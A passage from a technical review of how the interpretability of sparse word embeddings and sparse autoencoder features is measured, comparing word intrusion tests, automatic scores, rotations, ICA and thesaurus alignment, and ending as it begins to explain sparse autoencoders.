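Murphy and colleagues applied the test to word vectors, using dimensions in place of topics. Each set contained the five words with the highest values on a dimension and one intruder, a word from the bottom half of that dimension's ranking that was also in the top 10% on some other dimension. One set, from the 1,000-dimension NNSE vectors, is "bathroom, closet, attic, balcony, quickly, toilet", where "quickly" is the intruder and the other words are parts of a house.

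But "quickly" is also the only adverb in the set, so a judge could find it without noticing the theme. Faruqui and colleagues' example has the same weakness. In "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity", the intruder is "identity", the only word that cannot serve as an adjective. It is harder to say what concept the other four words have in common.

Faruqui et al. and Subramanian et al. chose intruders by the same rule but showed only four top words. A random guess is therefore right one time in six in the NNSE test and one time in five in the other two. The table gives the percentage of intruders that judges found. For NNSE, the dense vectors are SVD vectors with the same number of dimensions. "Overcomplete" refers to the Faruqui et al. vectors, which Subramanian et al. tested again alongside SPINE.

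| Year | Sparse vectors tested | Dense score | Sparse score | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | NNSE, 50 dimensions | 44.0 | 72.0 | 16.7 |
| 2012 | NNSE, 300 dimensions | 46.3 | 92.3 | 16.7 |
| 2012 | NNSE, 1,000 dimensions | 27.7 | 85.7 | 16.7 |
| 2015 | Overcomplete, four sets pooled | 57 | 71 | 20 |
| 2017 | Overcomplete, from GloVe | 23.0 | 28.2 | 20 |
| 2017 | Overcomplete, from word2vec | 26.1 | 41.8 | 20 |
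| 2017 | SPINE, from GloVe | 23.0 | 68.4 | 20 |
| 2017 | SPINE, from word2vec | 26.1 | 74.8 | 20 |

Murphy and colleagues tested every dimension of the smaller models and 300 random dimensions of the largest. Three Mechanical Turk workers judged each set, and the majority answer counted. Subramanian and colleagues tested 300 dimensions of each kind of vector, also with three workers and a majority vote. When all three workers disagreed, the researchers picked one of the three answers at random, which keeps the score for guessing at 20%. Faruqui and colleagues tested 100 dimensions before and 100 after the sparse recoding and averaged the scores of three judges. The judges scored 61%, 53% and 56% on the dense vectors and 71%, 70% and 72% on the sparse ones.

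Within each study, the sparse vectors did better in every comparison. With 300 questions, chance can move a score of 68% by about five points either way, so it is unlikely to explain the large gaps for NNSE and SPINE. With 100 questions the margin is about nine points, so the 14-point gain reported in 2015 is the least certain of the results that researchers reported for their own methods.

Judges can score near 20% without guessing. For the original GloVe vectors, at least two of the three workers agreed on 76% of the questions, compared with 52% expected from random answers. The vote found the intruder in only 23% of the questions, so on at least 53%, two or more workers chose the same wrong word. The sets probably contained many words like "taxis", which belonged to the dimension but looked more out of place than the intruder.

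### Why one method scored both 71% and 28%

The overcomplete vectors scored 71% in the test that Faruqui and colleagues ran and 28.2% or 41.8% in the test that Subramanian and colleagues ran. The two tests differed in several ways at once:

| | Test of 2015 | Test of 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting vectors | GloVe, skip-gram, Global Context and multilingual, with one pooled score | GloVe and word2vec, scored separately |
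| Choice of dimensions | the 25 with the highest variance from each set | 300 at random from each set |
| Dictionary size | 500 to 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Vocabulary | no stated limit to frequent words | 17,000 frequent words |
| Judges | three people, scores averaged | three Mechanical Turk workers per question, majority vote |

Pooling alone does not account for the gap. If the vectors made from GloVe and skip-gram (a form of word2vec) had also scored 28.2% and 41.8% in 2015, the pooled score would have been 67% even if the judges had found every intruder in the other two sets. Perfect scores on two whole sets are not realistic, so at least one other difference must have mattered.

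The dense vectors scored 57% in 2015 but only 23.0% and 26.1% in 2017, although both studies used 300-dimensional GloVe and word2vec vectors trained on the same kinds of text. These vectors have no dictionary and no sparsity penalty, so neither dictionary size nor tuning can explain the drop. Pooling is again not enough to explain it. If GloVe and word2vec had scored as low in 2015 as they did in 2017, the judges would have had to find about 89% of the intruders in the dense Global Context and multilingual vectors for the average to reach 57%. That is very hard to believe, because the top words that Faruqui and colleagues print for one dense Global Context dimension are "due, positive, equal, focus, respect, better". Some of the discrepancy must therefore come from how the researchers ran the tests.

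The choice of dimensions is the most likely cause of the higher scores in 2015. On a dimension with high variance, some words lie far from the rest, and these words probably have more in common than the top words of an average dimension. If so, the 2015 test measured the better dimensions, while the 2017 test measured typical ones. This would raise the 2015 scores of both dense and sparse vectors, which fits the results. But this is still a guess, since neither study scored the same vectors using both ways of choosing dimensions.

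The judges may also have contributed, since the same three people judged all the questions in 2015 and may have taken more care than a changing group of paid workers. Carelessness alone can't explain a score of 28%, though, because the workers found 68% and 75% of the intruders for SPINE under the same conditions. The majority vote probably favoured the higher scores. If three judges are each right on 71% of the questions, independently and with their errors spread evenly, a vote with ties broken at random is right on about 84%. The restricted vocabulary should also have made the later test easier, since judges know frequent words better.

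The smaller dictionary may explain why the sparse vectors scored only slightly higher than the dense ones in 2017. Subramanian and colleagues gave the method 1,000 directions, where Faruqui and colleagues had used 3,000 for the same kinds of starting vectors, but otherwise kept the recommended settings. SPINE's own dimensions became less coherent with a smaller middle layer. However, NNSE scored higher with 300 dimensions than with 1,000, so a smaller dictionary is not always worse. Subramanian and colleagues also describe the method as allowing only non-negative values, whereas the 2015 test used the version that allows negative values.

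The overcomplete vectors had settings tuned for word similarity in both tests, so tuning doesn't explain why the same method got two different scores. It may help explain why SPINE beat them, since Subramanian and colleagues had tuned SPINE for coherence, using a score that earlier research had found to correlate with human judgements. Their test does show that SPINE's dimensions were more coherent than those of overcomplete vectors tuned for word similarity, but it is unknown how much of the lead comes from SPINE's design and how much from its tuning.

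### SPINE's score on French words

SPINE scored much lower when others tested it. In *From Communities to Interpretable Network and Word Embedding*, Prouteau, Dugué and Guillot (2024) compared it with their own method, SINr, which links words that occur together into a network, finds groups of closely linked words, and makes each group a dimension. They trained both methods on French news with a vocabulary of 323,000 words. For 200 dimensions from each method, they showed 19 master's students in language processing three top words and an intruder. The students found the intruder in 36% of the tasks for SPINE and 35% for SINr.

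These figures are not directly comparable with the 68% and 75% from 2017, because the students did not have to pick a single intruder. They could name two candidates, say that all four words went together, or say that they found no coherence. In a further 20% of the SPINE tasks and 25% of the SINr tasks, they hesitated between the intruder and another word. If they had been forced to choose and had guessed at random whenever they were unsure, both methods would have scored a little over 50%. That is still well below the 2017 result, even though a random guess is more likely to be right with four words than with five.

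Prouteau and colleagues point to the size of the vocabulary, which was more than twenty times the 15,000 words on which Subramanian and colleagues trained SPINE. Rare words can more easily reach the top of a dimension when there are so many words to rank. The language, corpus and judges also changed, so this explanation is as untested as those for the earlier discrepancy. Prouteau and colleagues also compare a score of 62% for SINr with the 26% that the original word2vec vectors scored in 2017. That comparison is unfair to word2vec because the 62% includes hesitations and cases in which students missed the intruder because they thought all the words belonged together.

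### What the test does not measure

The test covers only the words with the highest values in a dimension. In the largest NNSE model, a dimension has non-zero values for 1,818 words on average, and judges see five of them. If those five are all parts of a house, the dimension could get a perfect score whatever its other words are.

The test shows whether a dimension's top words resemble one another, but not what the dimension means for most other words. NNSE gives "pear" a value of 0.84 on a dimension of fruits, where "pear" is itself among the top words. But it also gives "pear" 0.10 on a dimension with "birch", "fir" and "spruce", and 0.07 on one with "patties", "slices" and "cubes". Judges could find the tree names coherent without learning what the 0.10 means for "pear", which a reader of its vector needs to know.

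The researchers use a dimension's values only to rank the words, so a dimension on which the top words barely stand out counts as much as one on which they have far higher values than the rest. The test also looks only at the highest values. A dense dimension may have a coherent group of words at its negative end, which the test would miss. Non-negative vectors such as those of NNSE and SPINE have no negative end, so this omission can only hurt the vectors they are compared with.

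Nor does the test involve any model that uses the vectors, so it can show only that a dimension is plausible as a concept.

### Automatic scores

Human judges are expensive, and each new set of vectors needs a new round of judging. Xia and Zhu therefore used an automatic version of the test, the distance ratio. For each dimension, it divides the average distance between the top words and the intruder by the average distance among the top words. A ratio of 1 means the intruder is, on average, as far from the top words as they are from one another.

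| Starting vectors | Dense | Overcomplete | SPINE | Xia and Zhu's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.99 | 1.12 | 1.25 | 1.27 |
| word2vec | 0.98 | 1.08 | 1.28 | 1.34 |

For each kind of starting vector, ranking the dense, overcomplete and SPINE vectors by this ratio gives the same order as the 2017 human test. The agreement doesn't extend to comparisons between kinds of starting vector. The overcomplete vectors made from word2vec have a lower ratio than those made from GloVe, but human judges found more intruders in them.

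Şenel and colleagues object that such a score comes from the embedding itself and need not reflect what people think. The problem can be serious for sparse vectors. Suppose that each top word has a value of 1 on the tested dimension and a value of 1 on one other dimension, where every other word has a 0. The distance between two top words is then √2. The intruder has a 0 on the tested dimension and a 1 on a dimension of its own, so its distance to each top word is √3. The ratio is √3/√2, or about 1.22, even though the top words have only the tested dimension in common. A ratio of 1.25 could therefore arise even if people saw no theme in the words.

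Distances between pairs of words also don't change with context, which Klindt and colleagues illustrate with the set "apple, orange, android". The intruder is "android" to someone thinking of fruit, but "orange" to someone thinking of operating systems. Human judges can infer the context from the whole set, while a fixed table of distances always gives the same intruder.

Şenel and colleagues proposed collecting the human judgements in advance. They compiled 110 categories, such as metals, sciences and cooking, with an average of 91 words each, from word lists made for schools. For a category with n words, they take the 5n words with the highest values on a dimension and calculate what share of the category's words are among them. They do the same for the 5n words with the lowest values. A dimension's score is the highest share over all categories and both ends, and an embedding's score is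 the average over its dimensions.

With a category of 91 words, this procedure covers 455 words at each end of the dimension instead of four or five at the top. If 30 of the 91 category words are among those 455, the dimension scores at least 33 out of 100. The score is also graded, whereas a majority vote of three people only passes or fails a dimension. (Şenel and colleagues treat this as a fault of the intrusion test in general, but the eight judges of 2009 gave each topic one of nine possible scores.)

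By this measure, dense GloVe vectors scored close to random numbers. This agrees with the 23% result from 2017, which was barely above guessing, and makes it seem even more likely that the 57% result from 2015 came from selecting dimensions. The method's weakness is its fixed list of categories. For example, the top words on one NNSE dimension are "pundits", "forecasters" and "commentators". This dimension is easy to interpret, but it scores well only if the list includes a matching category. Şenel and colleagues found that scores rose as they added categories, and they expect that a complete list would raise them further.

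### Reading a whole word vector

A person who wants to know how an embedding represents "mint" has to read all of the word's active dimensions. In *Sparser is better*, Guillot, Prouteau and Dugué (2023) aimed for about ten active dimensions per word, because experiments on short-term memory and on how people describe concepts suggest that people can handle roughly that many features at once.

The smallest NNSE model meets this target, with an average of nine active dimensions per word, but many other sparse vectors are far from it. SPINE leaves a word with about 150 active dimensions. Its score of 74.8% on the intrusion test suggests that a quarter of its dimensions fail, in which case almost 40 of a typical word's 150 would be unreadable. If a word had only ten active dimensions, two or three would be unreadable. Both estimates assume that words use readable and unreadable dimensions equally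 often, which nobody has measured.

Guillot and colleagues made vectors sparser by keeping only the k largest values for each word and setting the rest to zero, with k between 250 and 10. They scored the vectors by how well the cosines between them matched human ratings of word similarity. The scores for word2vec, SPINE and SINr held up until only 50 values remained, and SINr's even rose, perhaps because the smallest values were mostly noise. At ten values, few enough for a person to read, the scores fell, most of all for word2vec, but the vectors still contained some of the information.

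The strongest dimensions for "mint" illustrate such a reading. In the SINr vectors, one has "oregano" among its top words, which fits the herb, and another has "minting" and "hoards", which fit the making of coins. A third has "Gibson" and "Ibanez", two guitar makers. That dimension is easy to name, but its connection with "mint" is clear only to someone who thinks of guitars advertised as in mint condition. In SPINE, two of the three strongest dimensions are about food. Guillot and colleagues could not make sense of the third, which has "dial", "screams", "vibration" and "spadefoot", a kind of toad.

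They did not test whether people can read whole vectors, but they name this as the next step. The 2009 study by Chang and colleagues also included a suitable test, called topic intrusion. People saw the opening of a document with four topics and had to pick out the one that the model had not assigned to it. In a version for word vectors, people would see "mint" with three of its active dimensions and one inactive dimension, and would have to find the inactive one. This would test whether the dimensions suit the word, which the word intrusion test does not do.

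A reading of a dimension is also of limited use if it holds for only one training run. Prouteau and colleagues trained each method ten times and compared every word's nearest neighbours between runs. Usually more than 80% of the neighbours changed for SPINE, compared with 38% to 50% for word2vec and much less for SINr. This is firmer evidence of instability than Xia and Zhu's comparison of two SPINE runs, because a word's neighbours do not depend on how the dimensions are numbered. Part of the change in SPINE comes from the word2vec vectors it was trained on, which also differed between runs.

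### Language models as judges

Language models can now replace the human judges, which makes it practical to test far more than the top few examples. Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* for sparse autoencoders trained on a small language model. The usual automatic scores for such features depend on a written explanation of each feature, but the intruder test does not need one. Since these features respond to words in context, they used short passages instead of single words. Each question had four passages that activate the feature and one intruder that does not. They marked the active words in the four passages and random words in the intruder.

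They sorted each feature's activations by strength into ten equal groups and drew the four passages from one group at a time. This tested weaker activations as well, whereas the tests on word vectors had covered only the top words. The two authors served as the human judges for 56 features and found 65% of the intruders, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In the group with the strongest activations they found 78%, so a test of the top examples alone would have made the features look better than they are. Weaker activations were harder to interpret, but accuracy stayed above guessing even in the weakest group.

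Scores from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, had a correlation of 0.84 with the human scores. The model mostly rated the features as less interpretable than the humans did, so it was not relying on patterns too obscure for people. The smallest model in the study, Llama 3.1 8B, found only 27% of the intruders, and its scores had a correlation of 0.64 with the human scores. The human data are limited to 10 to 20 questions per feature, answered by researchers who had designed the test.

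Paulo and Belrose also tested whether the strength of an activation is meaningful. In this version, all five passages activated the feature, but the intruder did so more strongly or more weakly than the rest. When four passages came from the strongest group and the intruder from the weakest, Llama 3.1 70B found it 51% of the time. In the reverse case, it did so only about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The two cases should be about equally hard if activation strength simply measured how strongly a passage shows a concept, and accuracy should be at chance level in both if the features were simply on or off.

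Language models used as judges have their own biases. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an intrusion test for features of Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structure. The judge, a language model, found the intruder in 28% of trials when it came first in the list and in 40% when it came last. Shuffling the order evens out this bias over many trials, but a feature with only 24 trials can still score higher or lower because of chance differences in order. A fixed rule based only on which amino acids were present also found more intruders than the judge did. As with "quickly" among the parts of a house, a correct answer may come from a surface cue and not from the concept the feature is supposed to represent.

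## Whether sparsity is what makes dimensions interpretable

Judges identified intruder words more often with sparse vectors than with the dense vectors they came from, but the sparse vectors also differed in other ways. NNSE, the overcomplete vectors and SPINE all use new axes. NNSE and SPINE forbid negative values, and the overcomplete vectors and SPINE have more dimensions than the originals. Any of these changes might have made the dimensions easier to interpret.

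The zeros can't have made the dimensions interpretable directly. The intrusion test shows judges only the top words of a dimension, and setting a dense dimension's small or negative values to zero leaves its top words unchanged. A penalty can change the top words only by changing the axes or how each word is divided among them. So the question is whether other ways of choosing axes work as well.

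### Rotating the axes

Rotating an embedding preserves every dot product, so one can pick the most readable rotation without losing any information. Park, Bak and Oh (2017), in *Rotated Word Vector Representations and their Interpretability*, took their criterion from factor analysis, where psychologists rotate the factors behind a questionnaire until each question depends mainly on one of them. They trained 300-dimensional skip-gram and GloVe vectors on the English Wikipedia and looked for the rotation that minimises

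(1 − κ) × (word complexity) + κ × (dimension complexity).

The word complexity is the sum, over all words and all pairs of dimensions, of the product of the word's squared values on the two dimensions. It is zero if every word has only one non-zero value. The dimension complexity does the same for pairs of words on each dimension, and κ, a number from 0 to 1, sets the relative weight of the two complexities.

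In the toy embedding with "cat" at (2, 1) and "dog" at (1, 2), counting each pair in both orders, word complexity is 16. Rotating the vectors by 45 degrees lowers it to 9, the lowest any rotation can reach. But dimension complexity rises from 16 to 41, because both animals now have a large value on the second dimension. A low κ therefore favours the rotated version, with its "pet" dimension, and a high κ favours the original.

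Park and colleagues scored the results with a distance ratio, the automatic version of the intrusion test. (*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, a survey from 2021, describes this as a test with human annotators, but Park and colleagues considered human judges impractical for so many settings.)

| Vectors | Dimensions | Skip-gram | GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 300 | 1.258 | 1.095 |
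| Overcomplete, sparse | 3,000 | 1.089 | 1.050 |
| Overcomplete, sparse, no negative values | 3,000 | 1.081 | 1.074 |
| Rotated, κ = 0 | 300 | 1.479 | 1.248 |
| Rotated, κ slightly above 0 (parsimax) | 300 | 1.596 | 1.261 |
| Rotated, κ = 1 | 300 | 1.300 | 1.102 |

The top words show the same improvement. In one of the original skip-gram dimensions they are "mining, footballer, population, laps, settled", while in a rotated one they are "paintings, portraits, painting, drawings, painter". The rotated vectors have no more dimensions than the originals, contain negative values, and have hardly any exact zeros.

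The comparison between rotated and original vectors is fair, because rotation leaves the cosines between words unchanged and only the lists of top words differ. The comparison with the sparse vectors is much weaker, because Park and colleagues apparently measured distances within each set of vectors. Suppose each word has ten active dimensions of equal strength, and the top words of one dimension share only that dimension. Their cosine is 0.1, so their cosine distance is 0.9. An intruder that shares no active dimension with them is at distance 1, so the ratio of the two distances is only 1.11, even if the list has an obvious theme. The overcomplete vectors had scored higher than the dense ones with human judges and on Xia and Zhu's own version of the ratio. The table therefore shows that rotation improves dense vectors, but not that it works better than sparse coding.

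People could also interpret dimensions with negative values. The words at the negative end of the parsimax dimensions had an average ratio of 1.499, nearly as good as the 1.596 at the positive end. But a dimension with a coherent positive end usually had a less coherent negative end, and taking only the end with the larger values raised the ratio to 2.442. Most rotated dimensions thus have one readable end, although the criterion does not require this. Sometimes the two ends hold words that people use together, such as "depends" and "rely" at one end and "on" and "upon" at the other.

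In the row for κ = 1, the word complexity drops out and most of the gain disappears, which makes this row the most informative about sparsity. With about 306,000 words, the dimension complexity depends almost entirely on how much variance each dimension has, so minimising it mainly spreads the variance evenly. The rotations that work give each word a few large values and many small ones, which an L1 penalty also rewards. Park and colleagues still needed something close to sparsity, although they used no L1 penalty, exact zeros or extra dimensions.

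These gains are compatible with Zobnin's proof that rotation can't change the total interpretability of an embedding. Zobnin's total covers all the words, most of which lie in the middle of a dimension, whereas the distance ratio uses only the top five, and rotation can improve the top of every dimension at once. Because rotation raises one total and leaves the other unchanged, the two scores can't be effectively proportional, although Şenel and colleagues describe them that way.

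### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) also ends in a rotation, but it looks for the directions along which the values are least normally distributed, on the assumption that these are the unmixed meanings. A sum of many independent quantities tends towards a normal distribution, or bell curve, so a raw dimension that mixes many separate meanings should have values that look normal. Şenel and colleagues found no significant departure from normality in 255 of 300 raw GloVe dimensions.

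Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, applied independent component analysis (ICA) to 300-dimensional skip-gram vectors. They first centred the vectors and whitened them, which means rescaling them so that every direction has a variance of 1. Variance then no longer distinguishes directions, so ICA rotated the vectors based on the shape of the distribution along each axis.

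In practice, the least normal axes are nearly sparse. Suppose that on some axis one word in a hundred has a value of 10 or −10, in equal numbers, and the rest have 0. The variance is 1, as whitening requires. The average fourth power, a common measure of how far a distribution is from normal, is 100, compared with 3 for a normal distribution. The average absolute value, which L1 measures, is 0.1, compared with about 0.8. This axis scores far better than a normal one on both criteria. On English fastText vectors, the average fourth power on the median ICA axis was about 33.

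Yamagiwa and colleagues compared four choices of axes, again with a distance ratio:

| Choice of axes for the whitened vectors | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Original axes, rescaled only | 1.04 |
| Principal axes | 1.13 |
| Varimax, one of the rotations that Park and colleagues used | 1.26 |
| ICA | 1.57 |

All four sets are rotations of the same vectors, so they have the same number of dimensions and the same distances between words. Only the direction of the axes differs, which makes this the cleanest comparison so far. But the score is computed automatically, and Yamagiwa and colleagues did not include methods with an explicit sparsity objective. Their ratio of 1.57 also isn't comparable with those from other papers, which used different texts and distance measures.

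The gap between varimax and ICA is harder to explain. On whitened vectors, every value of κ leads to the rotation with the largest sum of fourth powers, and Yamagiwa and colleagues did get 1.26 for all four settings they tried. Varimax therefore also searches for non-normal axes. ICA used a different measure of non-normality, which grows only linearly for large values. A few extreme words can dominate a sum of fourth powers, and this may have given varimax worse axes. If so, it matters how a criterion weighs large values against small ones, as well as whether it rewards uneven values.

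ICA vectors also behave somewhat like sparse ones. "Ferrari", for example, has large values on an axis of cars and an axis of Italian words. Yamagiwa and colleagues kept only the ten largest of each word's 300 values and tested the vectors on analogies about the capitals of well-known countries. ICA vectors scored 0.90, close to the 0.97 they score with all 300 values, while vectors on the original axes scored 0.26. But on analogies that turn adjectives into adverbs, ICA vectors scored only 0.02 with ten values, compared with 0.13 with all 300.

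The ICA axes also recur from one embedding to another. Yamagiwa and colleagues ran ICA separately on vectors for seven languages and used a dictionary to match each English axis with the most similar axis in each other language. They fitted nothing else across languages, yet the nearest foreign vector to an English word was its correct translation 19% of the time, averaged over five languages. The figure was 1% with principal axes and 85% with a mapping fitted to translation pairs, so the shared axes account for only part of what the languages have in common. When they first applied a random rotation and rescaling to the vectors, ICA still reached 19%, because it recovers axes from the shape of the cloud of words and not from the embedding's arbitrary orientation. Honkela and colleagues in 2010 and Musil and Mareček in 2022 had already found readable axes with ICA, but without the comparison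 across languages.

### Assigning a meaning to each dimension in advance

Rotation and ICA both favour uneven values, so they can't show whether dimensions can be interpretable without such values. Another approach is to specify what each dimension should mean. In 2017, Şenel and colleagues mapped finished GloVe vectors onto 110 human-made categories. The resulting dimensions scored far higher for interpretability than GloVe's, but the score used the same categories as the mapping, so a high score was expected.

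A follow-up had a more independent test. Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2018), in *Imparting Interpretability to Word Embeddings while Preserving Semantic Structure*, took 300 groups of words from Roget's Thesaurus, such as those for warfare, food and teaching, and assigned one group to each dimension of a GloVe embedding. They then added a term to GloVe's objective that applies only to words in a group, and only on the group's own dimension. If x is the word's value there, the extra cost is proportional to

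½e^(−2x) for x below 0.5, and 1/(4ex) otherwise.

The loss falls as x grows, and fastest where x is low, so training pushes a word in the judgement group, such as "award", towards a high value on the judgement dimension. The objective does not reward small values elsewhere or forbid negative ones.

The term directly affects about 33,000 of some 90 million numbers. It affects other words indirectly, because GloVe places words with similar contexts close together. "Guerrilla", "insurgency" and "mujahideen" reached the top of the warfare dimension, although they weren't in its group. The same mechanism caused errors in the taste dimension, whose group includes "polish" in the sense of refinement, which also brought "Warsaw" and "Kraków" into that dimension.

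Five people then took an intrusion test with one question for each of the 300 dimensions. On average they found 28% of the intruders for ordinary GloVe and 71% for the aligned vectors, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Individual scores on the aligned vectors ranged from 57% to 81%. SPINE's 68% and 75% come from a different test, but the scores for ordinary GloVe, 28% here and 23% there, suggest the two tests were about equally hard. The aligned vectors also did slightly better than ordinary GloVe on word similarity, with an average correlation of 0.579 compared with 0.552, and about equally well on analogies.

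This is the best evidence that a sparsity penalty is unnecessary, since it comes from human judges and from dense vectors of ordinary length. The values in the aligned vectors could still be more unevenly distributed than those in GloVe's, because Şenel and colleagues did not report their distribution.

One of their baselines suggests a simpler explanation for why some dimensions are readable. They picked 300 words at random and replaced each GloVe vector with its dot products with those words' vectors. This method uses no thesaurus or penalty, yet it raised an automatic interpretability score from 29 to 48, compared with 65 for the aligned vectors. When a dimension points in the direction of "piano", the words most similar to "piano" score highest on it, so a reader can easily find a theme. A randomly oriented axis usually doesn't point toward any particular word. However, the correlation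 with human similarity ratings fell from 0.552 to 0.115, because overlapping directions distort the cosines.

The same experiments provide little evidence that adding dimensions makes each one clearer. The aligned vectors scored 70 with 200 dimensions, 65 with 300 and 62 with 400. Larger versions needed smaller thesaurus groups, which may explain part of the fall, but ordinary GloVe also scored slightly lower with 400. NNSE scored best with 300 dimensions, not 1,000.

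### Checking sparse dimensions against a knowledge base

Berend (2017), in *Post-ACL notes on the interpretability of sparse word representations*, motivates sparse codes with the example that a dense vector has, in effect, a value for how cute cement is, which a sparse vector can omit. Berend warns, however, that sparse codes need not line up with common-sense concepts. To investigate, Berend matched sparse dimensions with ConceptNet, a large database of everyday facts, such as that a poodle is a dog. For each dimension, the method found the fact most strongly associated with the words active on it.

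The first few matches give mixed support for the sparse codes, though Berend considered it firm. A dimension with "amendment", "decision" and "inquiry" got the label "law", which fits. One with "village" and "neighbourhood" and another with "coal", "oil" and "food" are also coherent, but both got the same label, "found in a house".

Balogh, Berend and colleagues (2020) tested this on a larger scale in *Understanding the Semantic Content of Sparse Word Embeddings*. They made three sparse versions of the same GloVe vectors, each with 1,000 dimensions, no negative values and the same L1 penalty. The first used a learned dictionary, the second used the centres of 1,000 clusters of words, and the third used 1,000 actual word vectors chosen to be as close to perpendicular to one another as possible. For each dimension, they took the ten words with the highest values and ten random words with a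 value of zero, and counted how many steps in ConceptNet separate the words within each set.

| Dictionary | Active dimensions per word | Dimensions whose top words are closer together |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | 53 | 66% |
| Cluster centres | 19 | 67% |
| Actual words | 60 | 73% |

In the learned dictionary, the top words for one dimension are "china", "chongqing", "tianjin" and other Chinese places. They are 1.8 steps apart in ConceptNet on average, while the words with zeros on that dimension are 3.4 steps apart. But on 30% of the learned dimensions, the top words were further apart than the words with zeros. If the top words had nothing in common, this would happen on about 50% of dimensions. ConceptNet has gaps and odd links, so some of these dimensions may be better than they look, but the one whose top words begin "contiguity, plume, maghreb, tchaikovsky" clearly isn't.

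The table also suggests that sparsity doesn't determine how readable a dimension is. The clusters gave much sparser vectors than the learned dictionary but nearly the same result. Actual words gave slightly less sparse vectors and a better result, perhaps for the same reason that the random-word baseline worked.

Balogh and colleagues also weakened the penalty from 0.5 to 0.1, which raised the number of active dimensions per word from 53 to 187 for the learned dictionary. The top 50 words of a dimension fitted its assigned concept better under the stronger penalty. Under the weaker one, a dimension covered more of the words that belong to its concept, but this is close to automatic, because more words are then active on every dimension. The better fit under the stronger penalty is evidence for sparsity, since the starting vectors, the number of dimensions and the ban on negative values stayed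 the same. But the dictionary did change, because the method learns a new one for each penalty. Balogh and colleagues left dense embeddings for later work, so we can't tell from their study whether sparse dimensions match human concepts better than rotated ones do.

### What a rotation cannot do

The best argument for the penalty is that it is the only method here that needs no labels and can also produce more axes than the original space has dimensions. Alignment with a thesaurus works only where someone has already written down the concepts. ICA and rotation need no labels, but they give a 300-dimensional embedding at most 300 axes, and a language has far more than 300 topics. Yamagiwa and colleagues list this cap as a limitation of ICA.

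An overcomplete dictionary removes that limit, but it allows infinitely many descriptions of each vector, so we need a penalty that selects one. Take a plane with three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and the diagonal (0.71, 0.71). We can write the vector (1, 1) as 1 of the first plus 1 of the second, as 1.41 of the diagonal, or as a mixture of the two. The L1 norm is 2 for the first description and 1.41 for the second, and minimizing it gives the diagonal alone. Minimizing the L2 norm gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0.71, with all three directions active. If words cluster along all three directions, no rotation of two axes can give each cluster its own axis, but an L1 penalty can still give a word in any of the clusters a description with one nonzero coefficient.

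Intrusion scores are averages over dimensions, so a method doesn't score higher for having a larger number of readable dimensions. If 71% of 300 aligned dimensions and about 70% of SPINE's 1,000 are readable, the totals are about 210 and 700, though some of SPINE's may be near-duplicates. Counting distinct readable concepts would test the argument better, but none of these studies did so.

### An experiment that would isolate sparsity

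Together, the comparisons show that changing the axes of a dense embedding is enough to make its dimensions readable, without exact zeros, a ban on negative values or extra dimensions. The comparisons do not show whether good axes have to be nearly sparse, because most of the successful methods favor uneven values and the remaining ones did not measure unevenness.

A direct test could apply a series of rotations to one set of whitened 300-dimensional vectors, from a random rotation with a high average L1 to the rotation with the lowest L1 that a search can find. Human judges would then take the intrusion test on a random sample of dimensions from each. Rotation preserves the distances between words and the number of dimensions, so a steady rise in scores as L1 falls would be good evidence that sparsity matters. The series should also include a rotation towards thesaurus groups that keeps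 L1 as close as possible to the random level. If judges could read those axes as well as the sparse ones, sparsity would be only one way to find interpretable axes.

Exact zeros hardly affect a dimension's top words, so testing whether they aid interpretability requires looking at whole word vectors. One could take the vectors that Guillot and colleagues made sparser without changing the axes, and run a word-vector version of the topic intrusion test at each level of sparsity.

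## Sparse autoencoders and how their sparsity penalty distorts features

Word2vec and GloVe give "cell" a single vector that covers its meanings in prisons, biology and batteries. A transformer computes a new vector each time the word occurs. It cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes one vector per token through a stack of layers that update each vector with information from other tokens. After a few layers, the vector for "cell" in "prison cell" differs from the one in "blood cell". These intermediate vectors are the model's activations. In GPT-2, a small language model from 2019 that interpretability researchers still use, each activation has 768 numbers.

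NNSE ran a separate search for each word's sparse vector, which was practical because a vocabulary is finite. But every new text produces new activations, and researchers now train on hundreds of millions of them, so they need a method that, like SPINE, computes a sparse vector in one step.

### More concepts than dimensions

According to the linear representation hypothesis, each concept has its own direction, and an activation is the sum of the directions of all the concepts present. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) illustrates this with the word "Canada", for which a language model may have to represent that it is a country, is in North America, is a noun and starts with C.

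A 768-dimensional space can hold only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold far more that are nearly perpendicular. The superposition hypothesis is that models use these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more concepts than they have dimensions. This would explain why a single coordinate of an activation vector often responds to several unrelated things.

The drawback is interference between concepts, which stays tolerable only if few of them occur at once. For example, three concepts can be represented in a plane by directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first is present, the dot products of the activation with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting the negative values to zero gives exactly the right answer. If the first two are present, the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the same step identifies the right two, but at half strength. If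 all three are present, the directions cancel and the activation is zero.

As with word vectors, undoing this packing takes an overcomplete dictionary, because a rotation adds no axes.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) computes a sparse vector z from an activation x, and then a reconstruction x̂ from z:

z = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ) and x̂ = W_d z + b_d.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the W's and b's are learned. Each position of z, often one of tens of thousands, belongs to one feature. A row of the encoder matrix Wₑ determines when the feature is active, and the matching column of the decoder matrix W_d is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction. Because these two vectors can differ, a feature may add something that does not match the condition under which it is active. (Many papers call such a unit a latent, and reserve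 "feature" for the concept in the model that it is meant to capture.)

The classic loss has the same two terms as NNSE, averaged over tokens:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

Some versions add a term that revives features which never become active.

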